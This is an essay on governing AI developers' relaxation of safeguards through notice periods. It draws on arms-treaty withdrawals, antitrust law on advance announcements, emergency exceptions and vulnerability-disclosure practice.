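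OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the thresholds partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) a week before the proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. It also quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who was unsure that perplexity was exactly right for pacing development but preferred it to counting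 computing power alone.

Shared scores could save time during a notice period. If A and B had both published comparable figures, nobody would need to argue about whether B's model was roughly as capable as A's. But perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would not show whether B had a misuse filter, because a model can predict text equally well with or without one. The developers would also need a common test for safeguards. To compare perplexity, they would have to agree on which text to use and how to divide it up.

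Constantin points out that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Those omissions matter for a cascade because if B crossed a shared threshold without safeguards and faced no consequences, A would have the same grievance as before, and C and D would see that the agreement had not protected A.

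Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post. That is too harsh, because the plan would require proof of safeguards at each step, but limits that evolve do create a risk. If the developers agreed to loosen a shared limit, they could all relax their safeguards on the same day, without having to cite a rival or wait for one. A notice period for changes to the limit itself would give outsiders a chance to object before that happened.

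## What happened during notice periods in arms treaties

Arms treaties commonly let a member leave only after months of notice and a written explanation. Governments have therefore had to wait out notice periods, which no frontier developer has yet had to do before relaxing a safeguard. A state that leaves is roughly in developer A's position. It often blames another state, as A blames B, and the other members must decide whether to stay, as C and D do.

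### Why treaties have exit clauses

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes an exit clause as a kind of insurance. Governments can't know how a treaty will turn out, so more of them will join, and accept stricter obligations, if they can leave later. But if leaving is too easy, they may quit whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and members who expect this will put less effort into complying. Some governments will never join a treaty that is too hard to leave, and others will break it if it becomes more burdensome than they expected.

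A notice period makes sudden exits harder because the departing state remains bound until the period ends and is responsible for any breach before then. According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), this discourages governments from leaving a treaty and immediately doing what it prohibited. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) suggests that a long notice period might also attract members, since each has less to fear from another's sudden departure. Under the general law of treaties, a government can take back its notice at any time before the notice takes effect.

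Few treaties make a government explain why it is leaving. Helfer describes the usual notice as a formal letter of two or three paragraphs that gives little more than the date. Arms treaties are the main exception. They typically let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests", and they require it to say what those events are. The party judges for itself whether this condition is met. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the lawyer Egon Schwelb's view that it must still decide in good faith, but normally no court checks whether it did. World Trade Organization panels have reviewed security claims more strictly.

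A government could avoid all this by cheating in secret, and other states may never detect it. Helfer thinks a government that leaves a treaty openly, follows the procedure and gives its reasons usually does little damage to its reputation for obeying the law, although a dramatic exit can do more damage than a single breach. If that is also true of companies, a duty to declare will reveal more relaxations than it prevents.

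Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, looked for exit clauses in a random sample of 142 agreements registered with the United Nations. Helfer reports that 60 percent had one. Almost all the human rights agreements did, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of the agreements were between two parties, which may have affected the result. An older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 percent. The usual notice period is six or twelve months.

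Governments do use these clauses. Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, but they affected only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties, or 3.5 percent. The affected treaties therefore had several withdrawals each, on average. Helfer's interpretation is that these treaties turned out badly for many members at once, but it could also be that one departure led to another.

Some governments leave, or threaten to, because they want the other members to change. The United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1977 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 1984 to put pressure on both, and later rejoined them. The ILO required two years' notice, but the United States still left when the period ended and did not return until 1980. Losing a large member may have done more to change the ILO than the warning did.

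### North Korea stops its exit, then restarts it

A state withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state the extraordinary events that led to its decision. North Korea gave notice on March 12, 1993, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect two sites. The IAEA had asked for access because its measurements did not match what North Korea had declared about its plutonium.

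The complaint about inspections would be weak grounds for leaving under almost any reading of the clause, since a state hiding plutonium would make the same complaint. Britain, Russia and the United States, the treaty's official record-keepers, publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons amounted to extraordinary events. Their doubts had no legal effect, but the three-month notice period gave others time to act. On May 11, the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. American and North Korean diplomats met in New York in June, and on June 11, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The same statement included American assurances against the threat or use of force.

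North Korea's 1993 notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best example of a notice period stopping an exit. The deadline gave North Korea and the United States a reason to settle before June 12. However, the IAEA was still demanding inspections that North Korea had not agreed to, and North Korea, the state under suspicion, received security assurances in return for staying. An AI developer could similarly announce that it will remove a filter, then ask the government for favourable treatment in return for keeping it.

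The settlement was shaky. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor, which made it much harder to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. That October it agreed to freeze the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and help with new power stations. The freeze lasted until late 2002, though by then the United States was accusing North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment.

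On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing American hostility and a new IAEA resolution against it. It argued that it had suspended its 1993 notice with one day left, so the withdrawal would take effect the next day. A new three-month notice would have lasted until April 10. The other parties never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council first demanded that North Korea retract it after the country tested a nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006.

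Nobody had time to change course in 2003, although by then another three months of talks might not have swayed North Korea. No other state gave notice under the treaty in the next twenty years. Most had strong reasons of their own to stay, and North Korea's isolation made leaving look unattractive.

A rule for developers could easily prevent the manoeuvre of 2003 by providing that a suspended notice lapses, so that a developer that changes its mind must start a full new period. Otherwise, developer A could give thirty days' notice in March that it will remove a filter, suspend the notice on day 29 after developer B adds a filter, and for years keep the right to remove its own filter at one day's notice.

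### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles. Each feared that the other might be more willing to strike first if it could shoot down the missiles fired in reply. Either party could withdraw by giving six months' notice and describing the extraordinary events behind its decision.

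President George W. Bush's government gave notice on December 13, 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It wrote that states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some of them had recently shown they were prepared to use such weapons against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The government did not accuse Russia of wrongdoing in the notice, so Russia had nothing to correct. The states developing missiles were not parties to the treaty, and six months' warning gave them no reason to stop.

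The threat from new missile programmes was real, but Bush had called for moving beyond the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a speech on May 1, 2001, more than four months before the attacks of September 11. The attacks probably made the decision to withdraw easier to defend rather than causing it, much as one AI developer can use a rival's release as a pretext for a step it had already planned.

President Vladimir Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. During the notice period, the two governments negotiated a treaty to reduce their deployed long-range warheads and signed it on May 24, 2002. The United States left the ABM Treaty on June 13 and broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska two days later. On June 14, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to ban land-based missiles with multiple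 warheads. START II had never come into force, and Russia had approved it only on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived.

The American exit set off a small cascade. Russia waited until the exit took effect and reacted the next day, much like a developer whose clause counts only relaxations already in force. The long notice period may have kept the reaction mild by giving the two governments time to agree on something else. But Russia had little money for an arms race in 2002 and wanted better relations with the West, so it might have reacted mildly to a sudden exit too.

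### The INF Treaty and a 60-day ultimatum

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty comes closest to the situation a competitor-conditional clause addresses, because one party justified leaving by accusing the other of cheating. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the agreement, and in late 2017 it publicly identified the missile as the 9M729.

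On December 4, 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would suspend its obligations under the INF Treaty in 60 days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal and a statement of reasons, but it did not require the 60-day ultimatum. Together, the two periods gave Russia 241 days' warning.

The accusation was fairly specific. Four days before the ultimatum, the American director of national intelligence said Russia had concealed the violation by testing the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in some cases, and over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Russia said the missile could fly no farther than 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violations, especially over launchers in Romania that it thought could fire banned cruise missiles.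 In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's container to foreign military attachés. American officials replied that looking at a missile doesn't show how far it can fly.

The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors had no right of access to resolve the dispute. On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on August 2 before either side had corrected anything.

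Russia had built and deployed the missiles, and probably considered them worth more than the treaty. It also had reason to doubt that compliance would keep the United States in the treaty. President Donald Trump had announced on October 20, 2018, more than six weeks before the ultimatum, that he intended to leave. He had also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such missiles, and Russia could not change that. B would have the same doubt if A's executives had been telling customers for weeks that A would remove the filter.

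The suspension in February also weakened the six-month notice period that followed. Treaty obligations normally continue until notice runs out, but international law lets a party suspend them in response to another party's serious breach. The United States could therefore start making parts for banned missiles before the treaty ended. On August 18, sixteen days after it ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. A notice period for AI developers would lose much of its value if a developer could suspend the safeguard during that period by alleging a violation.

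Putin offered not to deploy missiles of this kind in any region unless American ones appeared there. In August 2025 Russia dropped this restraint, citing American deployments. This reaction came six years after the treaty ended, long after the notice period.

### Open Skies: two exits in a row

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. A member that wanted to leave had to give at least six months' notice, and the other members had to meet 30 to 60 days after the notice to consider the effects of the withdrawal. The United States gave notice on May 22, 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo wrote that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The members met on July 6. Russia rejected the accusations, and the United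 States left on November 22.

Russia then asked the remaining members, many of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not give the United States the photographs they took over Russia. It did not get the guarantees it wanted. It gave notice on June 18, 2021, a few weeks after the Biden administration had decided not to rejoin, and left on December 18.

Russia left almost nineteen months after the American notice. It had waited for the American exit before filing its own notice, so the two notice periods ran one after the other. An election in between replaced the government that had started the process, but neither country used the extra time to save its membership.

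### The landmine convention: five states leave together

The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa Convention, offers a test with more member states. It bans anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them. Article 20 requires a departing state to notify all other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and to explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months later or, if the state is then fighting an armed conflict, when that conflict ends.

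On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines (Charter 97, *Poland, Baltic States Withdraw From Treaty On Banning Anti-Personnel Mines*). Twelve days earlier, Lithuania had become the first country to leave a similar treaty on cluster munitions. In April, Finland's prime minister backed leaving the mine treaty. The three Baltic states filed their withdrawal notices on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. The United Nations recorded the filings in separate circulars, including *Latvia* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025).

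All five governments cited the danger from Russia, and Poland also condemned Belarus. Outsiders could easily check that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and was using mines there, but whether mines would make the five countries safer was a matter of judgment. According to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), Canada, which had led the campaign for the treaty and had troops in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia's behaviour. The governments' believable reason seems to have softened Canada's criticism, even though Canada cared a great deal about the treaty.

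Many people tried to change the governments' minds. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records that the treaty's president, Tomiko Ichikawa, accepted an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates on June 17. In *Statement by the 22MSP President*, Ichikawa (2025) expressed deep regret the day after the Baltic notices and noted that these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. The members met in Geneva from December 1 to 5, before any exit had taken effect. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) writes that their final report expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, considered too weak.

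None of the five governments took back its notice. The Baltic states left the treaty on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. They left because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined, and their decision to acquire mines for defence was unlikely to make Russia stop threatening them.

The notice period doesn't seem to have slowed the group. Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal while the Baltic states were still members, so the five countries' notice periods mostly overlapped. All five were responding to the same threat, and none needed another's exit to justify its own. If several developers reacted to the same reckless release, their notice periods would overlap in the same way.

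The evidence that notice helped the five states coordinate is weak. Four of the governments had announced a common position 101 days before the first filing, and they could have agreed without a notice rule. But because the Baltic states filed on the same day, they also left on the same day, and none of them faced criticism as the only country outside the treaty. Developers under the same rule could also file together so that their notice periods expire together.

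The governments also used the notice period to prepare. By July 2025, Lithuania and Finland were planning to make mines, and Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania would begin increasing production in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. If a country needs months to set up a factory anyway, a six-month wait delays it little. The same would be true of a developer that needed thirty days to build an unfiltered version of its model.

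Ukraine also wanted to leave the treaty, but it was at war, so Article 20 would have delayed its exit until the fighting ended. It instead declared the treaty suspended from July 17, 2025, in a communication the United Nations circulated as *Ukraine* (2025). The members replied in Geneva that the treaty does not allow suspension. Helfer had warned that overly strict limits on leaving could lead to violations when compliance becomes burdensome. This looks like an example, since the member with the most urgent reason to leave could not lawfully do so during the war.

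Most other members have stayed. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counted 162 members and only five departures as of December 2026. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025. Most members don't border Russia, so they did not share the reason the five had given. The United States, which had never joined, loosened its policy on mines in December 2025, but nothing in Abramson's account suggests that the European exits caused this.

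### What the cases can and cannot show

| Case | Notice | Reasons given | Did anyone correct course in the interval? | Did others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 | Three months required and given; suspended with one day left | A military exercise and the demand for inspections | Yes, in part: North Korea stopped its exit after American assurances but did not accept the inspections | No |
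| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | Three months required; one day given | American hostility and an IAEA resolution | No | No withdrawals in the next twenty years |
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Six months | Missiles and weapons of mass destruction in the hands of others | No; Russia was not accused of anything | Russia abandoned START II the day after the exit |
| United States, INF Treaty, 2018–19 | A 60-day ultimatum, then six months | A banned Russian missile | No | Russia suspended its obligations the same day |
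| United States, Open Skies Treaty, 2020 | Six months | Russian limits on flights | No | Russia left almost thirteen months after the American exit |
| Five European states, landmine convention, 2025–26 | Six months each | The danger from Russia | No | The five left within eight weeks of one another; no others had by December 2026 |

An exit stopped in only one of these six cases, but that cannot be used to estimate how often notice works. There are few cases, and most are well known because a state left. The table would not include a government that considered leaving but gave up because it could not face six months of criticism. Helfer's much larger collection does not fill this gap, because he excluded notices that governments withdrew before they took effect, which are the successes most useful for evaluating notice periods.

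Several of the cases also provide little evidence about whether an accused party will correct its behaviour. Russian conduct did not prompt the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and the mine treaty did not bind Russia. North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 left no time for correction. The INF and Open Skies disputes are more informative. In both, Russia denied the charge and made no changes that satisfied the United States. In 1993 North Korea and the United States negotiated, and one side had something to offer. The notice period gave them a deadline, but it would probably have achieved little without the negotiations.

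Notice could work better or worse for companies than for states. A government that leaves a treaty answers to voters and allies, who may approve if they feel threatened, but most of a developer's customers and staff have no comparable reason to want a filter removed.

Six months is short for a missile programme but very long in AI, where a lead may last only about 90 days. Developers could not be expected to wait as long as governments do, but they may not need to, because B could add a filter in a few weeks, whereas Russia would have had to destroy missiles and launchers under supervision. But if B makes decisions slowly, a thirty-day period might end before its managers have begun the kind of talks that North Korea and the United States needed until the last day to finish.

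Outsiders would also find it easier to check some claims about B. A laboratory can test B's filter as an ordinary customer, whereas nobody outside Russia could fly a 9M729 missile to measure its range. Such a test could have settled a dispute like the one over the INF Treaty within the first 60 days. Claims about B's security or internal monitoring would be much harder for outsiders to check, as claims about the missile were.

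No higher authority can reliably stop a state from leaving a treaty. North Korea miscounted its notice period in its own favour, and the other members could only object. A regulator, by contrast, could reject an AI developer's notice as invalid, order it to keep the safeguard in place and fine it for disobeying. The treaty record is therefore a better guide to voluntary commitments between developers, which they could abandon in much the same way, than to a notice period that a government enforces.

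## Writing the requirement: emergencies, competition law and weaker promises

A regulator that can reject developer A's notice needs a written rule to judge it by, and a badly written rule could do harm. Competitors might use their notices to coordinate. A developer might have to leave a faulty safeguard running for a month because the rule made no exception for emergencies. Companies might make fewer promises if they expected heavy penalties for breaking them.

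### Announcements that rivals can answer

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or output, and a court can infer an agreement even if the rivals never met or signed anything. Advance announcements can help them reach one. A company that says it will raise its price next month can see how its rivals respond before it loses any customers. It can then go ahead if they announce the same increase and back out if they don't. B, C and D would similarly learn from A's notice what A planned to do, when, and what would change its mind.

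In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against the four American makers of lead additives, which oil refiners mixed into petrol to stop engines from knocking. The two largest, Du Pont and Ethyl, sold about 72 percent of the additives in 1974. The companies' contracts promised customers at least 30 days' notice of a price increase, and Du Pont and Ethyl usually gave a few days more. The FTC argued that the extra days, together with two other pricing practices, made it easier for the companies to keep prices high and uniform, though it did not allege that they had agreed on anything. In 1983 it ruled against Du Pont and Ethyl.

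A federal appeals court overturned that ruling in *du Pont v. FTC* (1984). The court held that when companies act independently, the Commission must at least show that they had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason of their own. Ethyl had started giving notice when it was the only producer and had no rival to signal to, and refiners used the notice to plan their purchases. The court also doubted that a few extra days mattered, because customers called the other producers as soon as they heard of an increase, so everyone usually knew within hours.

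One episode in the case supports both sides. In August 1977 Du Pont gave 30 days' notice of a price increase, Ethyl then announced a smaller one, and Du Pont cut its own to match. Customers got the smaller increase, but the notice also let the companies settle on a common price before either had sold anything at a different price.

The airlines went much further. Eight of them jointly owned a company that collected fares and passed them to travel agents' booking systems. An airline could file a fare with a "first ticket date", a future day when it would go on sale. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), an airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a first ticket date some way off. The others filed the same fares if they agreed, or different ones as a counterproposal, and the airlines kept postponing the date until all their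 fares matched.

They also used codes in the footnotes to link one route to another. In April 1989 Delta offered cheap tickets on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, while American wanted to limit the discount to a few flights. American filed equally cheap fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's main airports, with the same footnote code and an expiry date a few days away. Delta understood the offer and restricted its discount, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. For many travellers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

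The government identified more than fifty such agreements between 1988 and 1990. An economist estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million on just 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The airlines settled without admitting anything. For ten years they could not use first ticket dates or announce precise future fares in other ways, such as press releases. They could still say in general terms that they expected fares to rise, publicly advertise the end of a sale, and lobby the government. Air Freight News reports that the Justice Department raised the issue again when it sued to block JetBlue's merger with Spirit, complaining that airlines were posting fare changes on the same system and quickly cancelling them.

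The two cases differ partly in who could use the announcements. Refiners could plan around Ethyl's notices, but passengers gained little from the airlines' ticket dates, which were wrong 54 percent of the time. Travel agents could not see the footnote codes.

By that test A's notice looks legitimate, since hospitals, customers and security agencies could all prepare for the removal of a filter. But its form resembles a first ticket date, because it gives an exact day, A can withdraw it without penalty, and it depends on what a named rival does. Just as American would withdraw its Atlanta fares if Delta limited its discount, A would keep its filter if B added one. A notice period is meant to lead to both developers having filters, so the rule would look most like an illegal bargain when it achieved its purpose.

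A and B could not defend their agreement by arguing that it made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional body's ban on competitive bidding, which the engineers had defended by arguing that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. A and B would need to show that they had made no agreement, which is easier if a statute ordered A to file the notice. If the developers instead agreed among themselves to wait thirty days before any relaxation, a customer could challenge that agreement.

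### The lawsuit over slowing down

Customers have already challenged something similar. On September 18, 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

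The plaintiffs date most of the alleged agreement to September 12, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers wrote of the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that such coordination would need a competition-law waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

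The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption. A rule that made each developer decide alone and report to a regulator would therefore avoid most, but not all, of what they object to. If company A published a notice, company B replied that it would add a filter, and A then withdrew the notice, a plaintiff could quote all three statements much as this complaint quotes the four executives. Customers who prefer a model that never refuses could claim that the two companies had agreed to sell them a worse one.

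The companies have asked for protection from such suits. Amodei wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Some senators tried to use the annual defence bill to exempt AI from competition law (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a separate bill meant to keep competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

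Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the large developers wanted protection from newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

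Competition lawyers tend to prefer guidance from the authorities to either an exemption or no action. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, for instance a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, thought existing law could not balance safety against competition, but still preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to change as technology develops. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety.

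The timing is also good for guidance. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC were rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in July 2026, having last issued a version in 2000. The agencies could add a page on notices of relaxation. But guidance binds only the authorities that issue it. Private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses, and a judge might disagree with the guidance.

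### To the regulator or to everyone?

A could send its notice only to a regulator. This would remove the competition problem, because C and D would learn nothing they could use to coordinate. But it would also remove most of the reasons for giving notice, since B would not hear that it had thirty days to repair its model, and customers and staff could not object.

Publishing the notice to everyone does not fully solve the problem, because the airlines' settlement covered precise announcements in press releases as well as messages on the fare system. The notice's contents matter more than its audience, so a statute could fix the date at thirty days after filing, leaving A no date to propose or postpone. It could also forbid A to mention prices, customers or future products, which would leave little for C and D to bargain over. A developer that withdrew a notice could have to wait two months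 before filing another on the same facts, which would discourage it from announcing a plan just to see how rivals react.

The regulator could also pass information between A and B. It would send A's evidence to B, and an independent laboratory would tell the regulator whether B had made the repair, so the two companies would have no reason to talk. This would make an illegal agreement less likely and harder to allege. Executives could still respond to each other in public, as Altman, Musk and Hassabis did to Amodei's essay on September 12.

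### Changes that cannot wait

Suppose a disease breaks out, and developer A's filter on questions about pathogens stops public health laboratories from getting help with a diagnostic test. A could exempt those laboratories within an hour, but a strict thirty-day notice rule would make them wait while the outbreak spread. The rule clearly needs an exception for emergencies, but a developer losing customers may also feel that it faces one.

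American agencies follow a similar rule when they write regulations. They normally publish a proposal, invite comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets an agency skip these steps for "good cause", such as when notice would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. The agency must publish its finding with brief reasons, and anyone the regulation harms can ask a court to review them.

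Courts have taken that review seriously. In January 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a regulation, without the usual notice, that let makers of heavy truck engines sell models that exceeded a pollution limit if they paid a penalty on each one. One company, Navistar, needed the change because its chosen technology had not met the limit and it was running out of the credits that had covered the shortfall. Competitors that had spent money on complying sued, and in June an appeals court struck the regulation down because it found no emergency beyond Navistar's own financial trouble. A would be in much the same position if it called the loss of customers to B an emergency.

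In 2004 the same court had accepted good cause for post-September 11 security rules that let the government revoke foreign pilots' licences. Waiting for comments could have left a dangerous person with a licence.

However, a court can act only after someone sues, and an emergency regulation does not expire automatically. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major regulations between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, often citing good cause. In a sample of 123 such regulations, agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77 but did not respond to the comments on 26 of them.

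The 30-day wait in the American statute also has an exemption for regulations that relieve a restriction, since companies need no time to prepare for a lighter burden. But when an AI developer relaxes its own safeguards, other people need time to prepare. A drafter who copied the American text would exempt almost every relaxation and defeat the purpose of the notice period.

The World Trade Organization limits emergency action mainly by time. In its Agreement on Safeguards, a "safeguard" is a temporary restriction on imports that protects an industry from a sudden surge. A government normally has to investigate before imposing one. If delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, it may act on a preliminary finding backed by clear evidence, but it has to notify the other members first. The provisional measure can last no more than 200 days. It should take the form of a tariff, which the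 government refunds if the full investigation does not confirm the preliminary finding.

The European Union used this procedure for steel on July 19, 2018, when it feared that new American tariffs would divert shipments to Europe. It finished its investigation and brought in longer-term measures on February 2, 2019, just before the 200 days ran out. The deadline forced the European Union to examine its case properly, but the protection still lasted until mid-2026, when it reached the agreement's eight-year limit.

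An emergency exception for AI developers could combine the court's test with the trade agreement's time limit. The court's test would exclude commercial losses. The time limit would make a developer restore its safeguard or justify a longer change, even if nobody sued. The emergency period has to be shorter than the notice period. If both lasted thirty days, a developer could declare an emergency, relax the safeguard at once, file an ordinary notice the same day, and never have to restore the safeguard.

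A refund requirement is harder to apply to AI safeguards, because Developer A could hand over the money it earned during a false emergency but could not take back the answers its model had given to someone planning an attack. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the emergency exception should not cover it.

### When publishing the reason helps attackers

B can learn what to repair from a detailed justification, but criminals can also learn which model to use. If A explains in its notice that B's model answers questions about a certain pathogen when the user writes in a certain way, anyone can try it during the three or four weeks B needs to respond.

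Security researchers have dealt with this problem for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the period is seven days. In July 2025 the team also began a trial of naming the affected company and product within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

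A notice of relaxation could work similarly. The regulator and B would get everything on the first day, and the public would learn the name of B's model and the kind of safeguard it lacks. If B has no filter at all, attackers could learn what they want to know from even that much, but they could also have found out by asking the model a question. Withholding details helps more when the weakness is subtle. It also makes A's claim harder for outsiders to check, so the public would depend on the laboratory that had seen the evidence.

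Announcing A's own plans creates a similar risk. If A gives notice that it will cut its night-time review team on May 1, attackers will know when to attack. A could announce the reduction without giving the hours, and hospitals and security agencies would still know to expect more misuse.

### Promising less

A duty that covers only promised safeguards gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a promise earns a developer trust worth 10, and there is a one in five chance that the developer will later stand to gain 100 by breaking it. If breaking the promise also brings a loss of only 20, the developer will break it when the time comes, and will lose 4 on average from having made it. If a new rule raises that loss to 150, the developer will keep its safeguard and give up the 100, which is an average loss of 20. That is more than the 10 the promise earns, so the developer would do better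 not to make it.

This assumes that people value the promise as much as before. A promise that is harder to break is more believable, and customers, staff and lawmakers might reward it more. If the trust were worth 30 instead of 10, the developer would again gain from promising. But few customers read safety frameworks, so the extra reward would have to come mostly from staff and governments.

Anthropic has similarly argued that its older Responsible Scaling Policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements. As Williams and Freund report, this could give a misleading picture of the risk. A duty that made it harder to relax safeguards would strengthen this incentive, because a developer that had crossed a threshold could no longer easily avoid the requirements that followed.

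The policy's record is better than the argument suggests. Anthropic writes that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It also says the policy led it to build more accurate filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that it could put all of the stricter safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Anthropic did not act on the incentive to overlook a passed threshold while the safeguards were affordable. That incentive would have been much stronger at the next levels, where Anthropic thought some measures might be impossible for one company. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

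Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for dropping the commitment openly, but they think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved governments to act. They think a report that the risk is unacceptably high will not cause the same reaction if the company carries on.

They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept fairly easily, such as minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. These would partly address the problem of weak commitments, because a developer has little reason to avoid a promise that is easy to keep, and an auditor can count staff more easily than decide whether a risk is acceptable. They would not replace a commitment to stop if the danger became too great.

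The rewrite also shows that whether a developer must declare a relaxation depends on where its promise starts. The old policy let Anthropic lower strong future safeguards if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic may have to strengthen. If competitors do nothing, Anthropic could end up with the same protection under either policy, but it would have to declare a relaxation only under the old one.

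A regulator could reduce this difference by basing the duty on what developers do. Each developer would have to describe the safeguards on every model it releases and give notice before weakening any of them. A company that promised little would still have to declare the removal of a filter already in use.

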